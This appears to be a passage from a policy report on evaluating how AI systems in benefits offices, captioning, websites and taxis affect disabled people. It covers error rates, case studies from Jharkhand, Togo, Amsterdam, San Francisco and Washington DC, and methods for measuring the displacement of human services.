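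The Social Security Administration (SSA) does publish some figures that come closer to measuring outcomes. On its *Social Security performance* page, the agency set a target of processing 83% of retirement, survivor and Medicare claims in time for the first payment due, but this target excludes disability claims. SSA's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2026 SSI Annual Report* (2026) group disabled adults who claimed Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money, by the year they applied, and show how many claims SSA allowed, denied or still had pending. An evaluator could use tables like these to see what happened to people who applied after a new system arrived, but not to tell which denials were wrong.

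### Exclusion and inclusion errors

An exclusion error occurs when an eligible person doesn't get a benefit, and an inclusion error when an ineligible person does. Two rates summarise them:

- Exclusion error rate = eligible people not paid ÷ all eligible people
- Inclusion error rate = ineligible people paid ÷ all people paid

(Some studies divide inclusion errors by all ineligible people instead, which usually gives a much smaller number, so readers should check which rate they are looking at.)

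Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 residents are eligible for a benefit, and the agency introduces an AI system that takes applications by phone and screens them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible and paid | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Eligible but not paid (exclusion errors) | 400 | 500 |
| Ineligible but paid (inclusion errors) | 200 | 50 |
| Ineligible and not paid | 7,800 | 7,950 |
| Exclusion error rate | 20% | 25% |
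| Inclusion error rate | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Correct outcomes overall | 94.0% | 94.5% |

The agency can report higher accuracy and far fewer improper payments even though 100 more eligible people go without payments. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to leave a disabled person without an income than to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

The agency's records would understate the exclusion errors. If 350 of the 500 excluded people never got through the phone system to apply, an audit of the agency's decisions would find only 150 wrong denials among 1,650 eligible applicants, an error rate of 9%.

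The overall rate can also hide which people are wrongly excluded. Suppose 200 of the eligible people have speech disabilities, and the agency paid 140 of them before the change and 60 after it. Their exclusion error rate rises from 30% to 70%, while the rate for the other 1,800 eligible people rises only from 19% to 20%.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) measured what people received after a digital change to a welfare programme. The trial covered about 15 million people in the Indian state of Jharkhand and tested automated identity checks, not AI, for subsidised food rations. In randomly chosen areas, households had to prove their identity at the ration shop, normally with a fingerprint that a machine checked against India's national ID system. Other areas kept the old rules for the time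 being.

The government hoped to reduce leakage, meaning food it paid for that never reached the households entitled to it. On average, the fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce leakage or significantly change the value of the food households received, but they made collecting rations more costly and troublesome. Households that had not already linked a national ID to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. Because these households were a minority, their loss barely changed the average.

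Later, the government began using the machines' transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. The evidence for this second stage is weaker because it rests on the timing of the change instead of random assignment. A government that looked only at its spending would have seen a saving but could not have told how much of it came from eligible families receiving less food.

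### Machine learning and cash aid in Togo

*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a system that chose who received cash in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government wanted to reach its poorest people quickly but had no up-to-date register of who they were. The researchers surveyed some phone users about their living standards, trained a model to recognise poverty from phone records, and used it to estimate which other phone users were poorest.

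The evaluation compared the people the system would select with the people survey data identified as poor, and did the same for other methods. How well the system performed in relative terms depended on which method it was compared with.

| Compared with | Exclusion errors under machine learning |
|---|---|
| Choosing people by where they lived, as the government had considered | 4% to 21% lower |
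| Methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have | 9% to 35% higher |

The first comparison was the relevant one for a government that had to act within months, and the model was an improvement. The second matters for a country that has such a register or has time to build one, because relying on phone data there could leave out more poor people.

The model needed phone records, so it could rank only people who used a phone. A full count of exclusion errors would also have to include people without phones, people who didn't hear about the programme and people who couldn't register. The comparison also covers only who would be selected, not how much the money helped them.

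### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

More recently, Amsterdam built and tested an AI model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city hoped it would be more accurate and less biased than its caseworkers. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the test.

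An early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced that bias by adjusting the training data, and the city then piloted the model on real applications. In the pilot, the model showed new biases against Dutch nationals and women and did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems, and the city abandoned it.

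Amsterdam compared the AI with the staff who already did the job and broke down the errors by group before deciding whether to go ahead. SSA has done neither with its chatbot. But Amsterdam's pilot measured only an early step. A wrongly flagged applicant might be paid in full after an investigation, be paid late, or give up. To learn which groups lost money, the city would have had to follow applicants until it paid them or turned them down.

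## When AI replaces or changes the service people used before

Displacement happens when an existing service shrinks or gets worse because of a new AI system. It mostly hurts people who still need the old service, including those who never use the AI, so a study that follows only the AI's users will miss it.

A hypothetical benefits office introduces an AI assistant and cuts its phone staff. Among disabled claimants, 60% use the assistant, and their chance of completing a claim rises by 10 percentage points. The other 40% still depend on the phone, and their chance falls by 20 points because it is harder to get through.

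Change for the whole group = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points

If disabled claimants who use the assistant gain 10 points and those who don't lose 20, two-thirds of the group would have to use it for the group to break even (20 ÷ (10 + 20)). If only 60% use it, the group ends up 2 points worse off on average, although a study of users alone would report a gain of 10 points. If 90% of nondisabled claimants use it, with the same gains and losses, they end up 7 points better off on average, and the gap between the two groups widens by 9 points.

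A randomised trial can be even more misleading. Suppose the office cuts the phone staff first, then gives a random half of disabled claimants access to the assistant. Everyone without access loses 20 points, while those with access lose 2 on average, so the trial shows the assistant raising completion by 18 points. This fairly estimates how much people need the assistant once the phone line has deteriorated, but it doesn't show whether the office should have cut the staff.

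### Captioners, phone lines and offices

The simplest kind of displacement is substitution, as when an employer that used to book human captioners for some meetings switches on automatic captions and stops booking them. The table covers 50 meetings for a hypothetical deaf employee, five of which are important enough for her employer to pay a captioner.

| Arrangement | Understood in the 5 important meetings | Understood in the other 45 | Average |
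|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner for five, nothing for the rest | 95% | 20% | 27.5% |
| AI captions for all | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Captioner for five, AI for the rest | 95% | 75% | 77% |

After the switch to AI, she understands nearly three times as much on average, but less of her pay review than before. Keeping the captioner for the five meetings avoids that loss but raises the average by only two points, so an evaluator looking at averages would see little reason to pay for the captioner.

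Most caption users in the 2025 survey described earlier thought human captions were better, so the loss in the important meetings is realistic. It is harder to say how often employers drop captioners, because there seems to be no regular count and bookings that are never made don't appear in any records.

Phone lines and offices can also disappear more gradually. If a line costs $500,000 a year to run and takes 100,000 calls, each call costs $5. If 80,000 of those calls move to an AI assistant and the line's budget stays the same, each remaining call costs $25. A manager may then close the line as poor value, though many of the remaining callers are probably people who couldn't use the assistant. An agency can also weaken one service staffed by people to strengthen another, as the US Social Security Administration did when it moved field-office staff to its national phone number.

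The replacement may also be unusable at a later step. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), from the American web accessibility group WebAIM, reports answers from 1,780 people, nearly all of them disabled. In the survey, 86% said PDF documents were likely to cause them significant problems, up from 75% in 2019. The sample was not controlled, so these percentages may not hold for all screen-reader users. But a blind claimant who used to answer questions by phone could easily lose access if a chatbot now directs her to a PDF form, however well it understood her question.

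### Accessible taxis after ride-hailing

A service can also shrink without anyone deciding to replace it, if a new competitor takes the customers who paid for it. The best-documented example is the decline of wheelchair-accessible taxis after Uber and Lyft arrived. Uber and Lyft drivers are human, so this is a precedent for robotaxis rather than evidence about AI.

San Francisco calls its wheelchair-accessible taxis ramp taxis. They cost more to run than ordinary taxis and also carry passengers who don't use wheelchairs. Suppose a ramp taxi costs $320 a day, including the driver's pay, and takes in $400 from 20 passengers at $20 each. Two of them use wheelchairs. If six of the other 18 switch to Uber, the taxi takes in only $280, and the driver stops driving it. Both wheelchair users lose their ride, though they still want it. To keep the taxi running, the city would have to pay the driver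 an extra $20 for each wheelchair trip.

Wheelchair-accessible taxi service in San Francisco declined steeply. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that rides fell from 1,378 in March 2013 to 768 in July 2014, a drop of 44%. (KQED gave the drop as about 56%, which is the share of rides that remained.) HuffPost cites a count in which the number of these taxis fell from 100 in 2013 to 64 in 2015. By 2019, only about 40 of the city's 100 ramp-taxi permits were in service, according to *TNCs and Disabled Access* (2019), a report by the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

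SFMTA blames ride-hailing, saying that qualified drivers left the industry and that taxi companies cut back their costlier accessible service to compete. The timing and economics fit this explanation, but the agency had no comparison city. In 2014 the city began paying drivers $10 for each paratransit wheelchair pickup, and it later added more incentives, so the decline might have been worse without them.

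Demand might also have fallen. SFMTA rejects this explanation, partly because 95% of the wheelchair users it surveyed in 2017 were satisfied with their most recent ramp-taxi trip. That figure leaves out anyone who had given up trying to get a ramp taxi.

It is also unclear what happened to the people who stopped riding. Wheelchair users made about 70,000 trips a year on the city's paratransit vans from 2012 to 2017, so there was no mass move to the vans. But the lost taxi rides numbered perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 a year, and a shift that small could go unnoticed in a total that SFMTA describes only as "relatively consistent". Riders have to book the vans at least a day ahead, so anyone who did switch could no longer travel at short notice.

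Blind people in San Francisco told the agency that ride-hailing had transformed their ability to get around. The apps made it easier to find the driver and pay without handling cash.

Ride-hailing companies eventually built up some accessible service. SFMTA's *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services* reports that in the third quarter of 2022, Uber completed 1,559 wheelchair-accessible trips in San Francisco and Lyft completed 270. Together that is about 610 trips a month, the same number of monthly trips that accessible taxis had lost by July 2014. Nobody has established that the same people were riding, and if they were, they had waited eight years. Uber also failed to complete a third of its requests, and it isn't clear that riders could use the city's subsidy, which covers 80% of the fare on paratransit taxi trips.

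### Washington's different pattern

Washington DC started with far fewer accessible taxis, only 20 of about 7,000 in 2014, according to a document published by DFHV, the city's taxi regulator. In 2025, taxis there completed more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides, about 96% of the city's total, the regulator's director told NOTUS for *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* Comparing those two years would suggest that accessible taxis did well while competing with Uber.

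Without Uber and Lyft, wheelchair users might have had even better taxi service. Since 2018, DC law has required larger taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets accessible. The Wash's *DC fails to enforce its own law, leaving wheelchair users stranded* found in late 2024 that only two of 18 companies complied, and that an estimated 2% to 6% of taxis on dispatch were accessible. The regulator said that strict enforcement would probably put many companies out of business, and that the lack of a similar rule for Uber and Lyft made this worse. If so, ride-hailing kept taxi companies from adding accessible taxis. But the regulator had waived the rule for four years, so it had reason to prefer that explanation.

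Something similar may have happened in New York. The city planned to make half its taxis accessible by 2020, but a District of Columbia report says New York couldn't sell the licences for accessible taxis after competition from Uber and similar services.

The figure of 166,000 rides is also hard to reconcile with what wheelchair users describe. Kelly Mack called a new city hotline for accessible taxis ten times and got one taxi. The 166,000 rides may include trips booked in advance under public contracts, or rides in accessible taxis by people who don't use wheelchairs. One official told a public meeting that drivers sometimes use the space in these taxis for luggage and groceries. Mack and another wheelchair user had more success with Uber in 2024, though accessible Ubers usually stopped running after 11 pm. But in July 2026, Mack told NOTUS that most of the accessible Ubers and Lyfts she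 ordered cancelled on her.

Robotaxis could repeat San Francisco's pattern. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes a guide-dog user in Washington saying that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse her about half the time. She would probably gain from a driverless car even if every taxi in the city disappeared. But wheelchair users could lose most of their on-demand service if robotaxis took the ordinary fares that keep accessible taxis in business. The early effect might be small, because the bill before the city council would allow a fleet of up to 200 robotaxis, but an evaluator should still count accessible taxis from the first day.

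### The web and AI-written code

AI can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, because it can change the other services they use. For example, it might lead to less accessible websites.

Each February, WebAIM runs an automated check of the home pages of the million most popular websites for failures to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard. WebAIM (2025) found failures on 94.8% of home pages, down from 95.9% in 2024. In 2026 the rate returned to 95.9%, and the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

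The table compares the last two years, using the 2026 figures from News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026).

| Home pages with | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any detected failure | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| An image with no text alternative | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| A form field with no label | 48.2% | 51% |
| A link with no text | 45.4% | 46.3% |

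The largest increase was in low-contrast text, which affects people with low vision but not someone who listens to the page through a screen reader. Among the problems that do affect screen-reader users, undescribed images appeared on fewer pages, but unlabelled forms appeared on more.

Opinions differ on how serious the reversal is. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) claims that it wipes out six years of progress. That is an exaggeration, because the failure rate only returned to its 2024 level, and pages averaged slightly fewer errors than that year's 56.8. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) suggests that a statistician would probably call the rise normal variation. With a million pages, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points, so it can't explain a rise of 1.1 points. Changes in which sites make the list could explain some of the rise.

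WebAIM's 2026 report says the trends "likely reflect" several changes in web development, including heavier use of ready-made code and AI-assisted coding. Gorla (2026), in *Accessibility in the age of AI*, also thinks AI probably played a part. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* emphasises the low priority that organisations give to accessibility and doesn't mention AI. The scan doesn't test the hypothesis that AI-written code is to blame, because it examines the finished page and doesn't record who or what wrote it.

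Some evidence makes the hypothesis plausible. KESQ's *Study* (2026) describes a test in which AudioEye asked five AI coding tools to build websites that met the guidelines, and the results missed basic standards. But AudioEye has a commercial interest, and since nearly all home pages fail, the important question is whether human developers given the same brief would have done better. In a survey by another vendor, Level Access, 51% of digital professionals who used AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. More code could therefore be going live without proper checks.

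News Wire suggests that AI tools carelessly add ARIA attributes, which describe parts of a page to screen readers. ARIA use did rise by 27% in a year, but its misuse can explain at most part of the increase in errors. The average number of errors rose from 57 to 59 on pages with ARIA and from 27 to 42 on pages without it. Pages without ARIA made up only about a fifth of the total but account for roughly half of the overall increase. AI may have written bad code for those pages too, but misused ARIA can't be why they got worse.

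A proper test would identify when particular sites began using AI coding tools, follow those sites over time, and compare them with similar sites that didn't use the tools. It would also separate sites that got worse from sites that were newly added to the list.

Even then, the scan covers only what software can detect on home pages, not whether a blind person managed to file a claim. In WebAIM's 2026 survey of screen-reader users, 32% said the web had become more accessible over the past year and 23% said it had become less accessible. AI tools may be helping some of them cope with bad pages. If so, a worsening web would most hurt people without such tools, and the survey probably included few of them. Only 8% of respondents reported none of the listed uses of AI, and 58% considered themselves advanced screen-reader users.

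### Help where there was none

AI displaces nothing when no service existed before. The average home page in the 2025 scan had 11 images with no text alternative, and no blind person could hire someone to describe every such image they came across. In the 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said they commonly used AI to generate image descriptions, and 41% used it for guidance through online tasks. These figures measure use rather than results, but people who keep using a tool presumably find it useful.

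AI offers some things that no human service could provide at any price. Claire Stanley, who is blind, told Washington's council that she felt free on her first driverless ride because she was in a vehicle by herself. A taxi driver could not have given her that. The American Foundation for the Blind reports that apps for people who can't rely on speech have begun using AI to create synthetic voices and predict what a user is typing. A human assistant who finished a person's sentences all day would be expensive and intrusive.

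The eye-screening programme in Tshwane likewise added a service that local primary care had lacked.

New capacity from AI could still lead to displacement later. If website owners assume that every blind visitor has an AI tool to describe images, they may stop writing descriptions. WebAIM's scan shows no sign of that so far, since the share of pages with undescribed images fell in 2026. When asked what would improve web accessibility more, 84% of screen-reader users surveyed chose better websites over better assistive technology.

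### Measuring displacement

The first step is to record the old service's staff, hours, prices, waits and completed transactions before the AI arrives, broken down by group, along with requests it couldn't meet. Missing data can make it impossible to measure what people lost. San Francisco could count ramp-taxi trips by people who qualified for its paratransit scheme, but not by other wheelchair users, so nobody knows how large the total loss was.

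Washington, D.C.'s law is a better model. It requires companies to record every request for an accessible ride that they couldn't fulfil and the postal code it came from, but the D.C. Council barred the regulator from releasing those records. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, San Francisco now has a public dashboard that shows requests, completed trips and whether the driver or the passenger cancelled. The dashboard covers ride-hailing, but an evaluator would also want the same figures for taxis.

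After the launch, the evaluator should track both services together. Suppose an office used to complete 1,000 claims a month by phone, and now completes 600 by phone and 300 through an AI assistant. The total has fallen by 100, which the assistant's figures alone would not show. If similar offices without the assistant still complete 1,000, introducing it probably caused the drop. The office should also link each person's attempts across the two channels, since someone who fails with the assistant and then succeeds by phone would otherwise look like an ordinary phone caller.

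Measuring access requires a separate survey of non-users. Washington, DC's Department of For-Hire Vehicles asked residents about trips they hadn't made and linked roughly 30% of the missing taxi and ride-hailing trips to a lack of accessible vehicles. Allowing for such trips, it estimated that the city needed at least 218 accessible taxis. The estimate is rough because people may overestimate how often they would have travelled.

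Use of the old service can also fall because the service has got worse. Washington's accessible-taxi hotline had 14 callers in October 2024, and only two of them had completed trips on record. One taxi company had already let its hotline drivers take other passengers because so few calls were coming in, which presumably made it harder for the remaining callers to get a taxi. A phone line can lose callers in the same way if an agency understaffs it.

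Comparing places helps separate the AI's effect from a decline that was happening anyway. A large agency could phase in closures, like the rollout described earlier, by shutting phone lines or counters in a few randomly chosen districts first.

The old channel has to stay open at its normal staffing until the results are in. For a benefit renewed once a year, that means at least a year, since someone who renewed just before the launch won't use the new system until the following year. Keeping the old channel open costs money, but so does rebuilding a service. Washington's hotline pilot aimed to hire 24 drivers for accessible taxis and hired six. NBC Washington reported that the city had spent $255,000 on it for 435 trips, or $586 each. Some of that was start-up cost, and later trips would be cheaper if the new drivers stayed.
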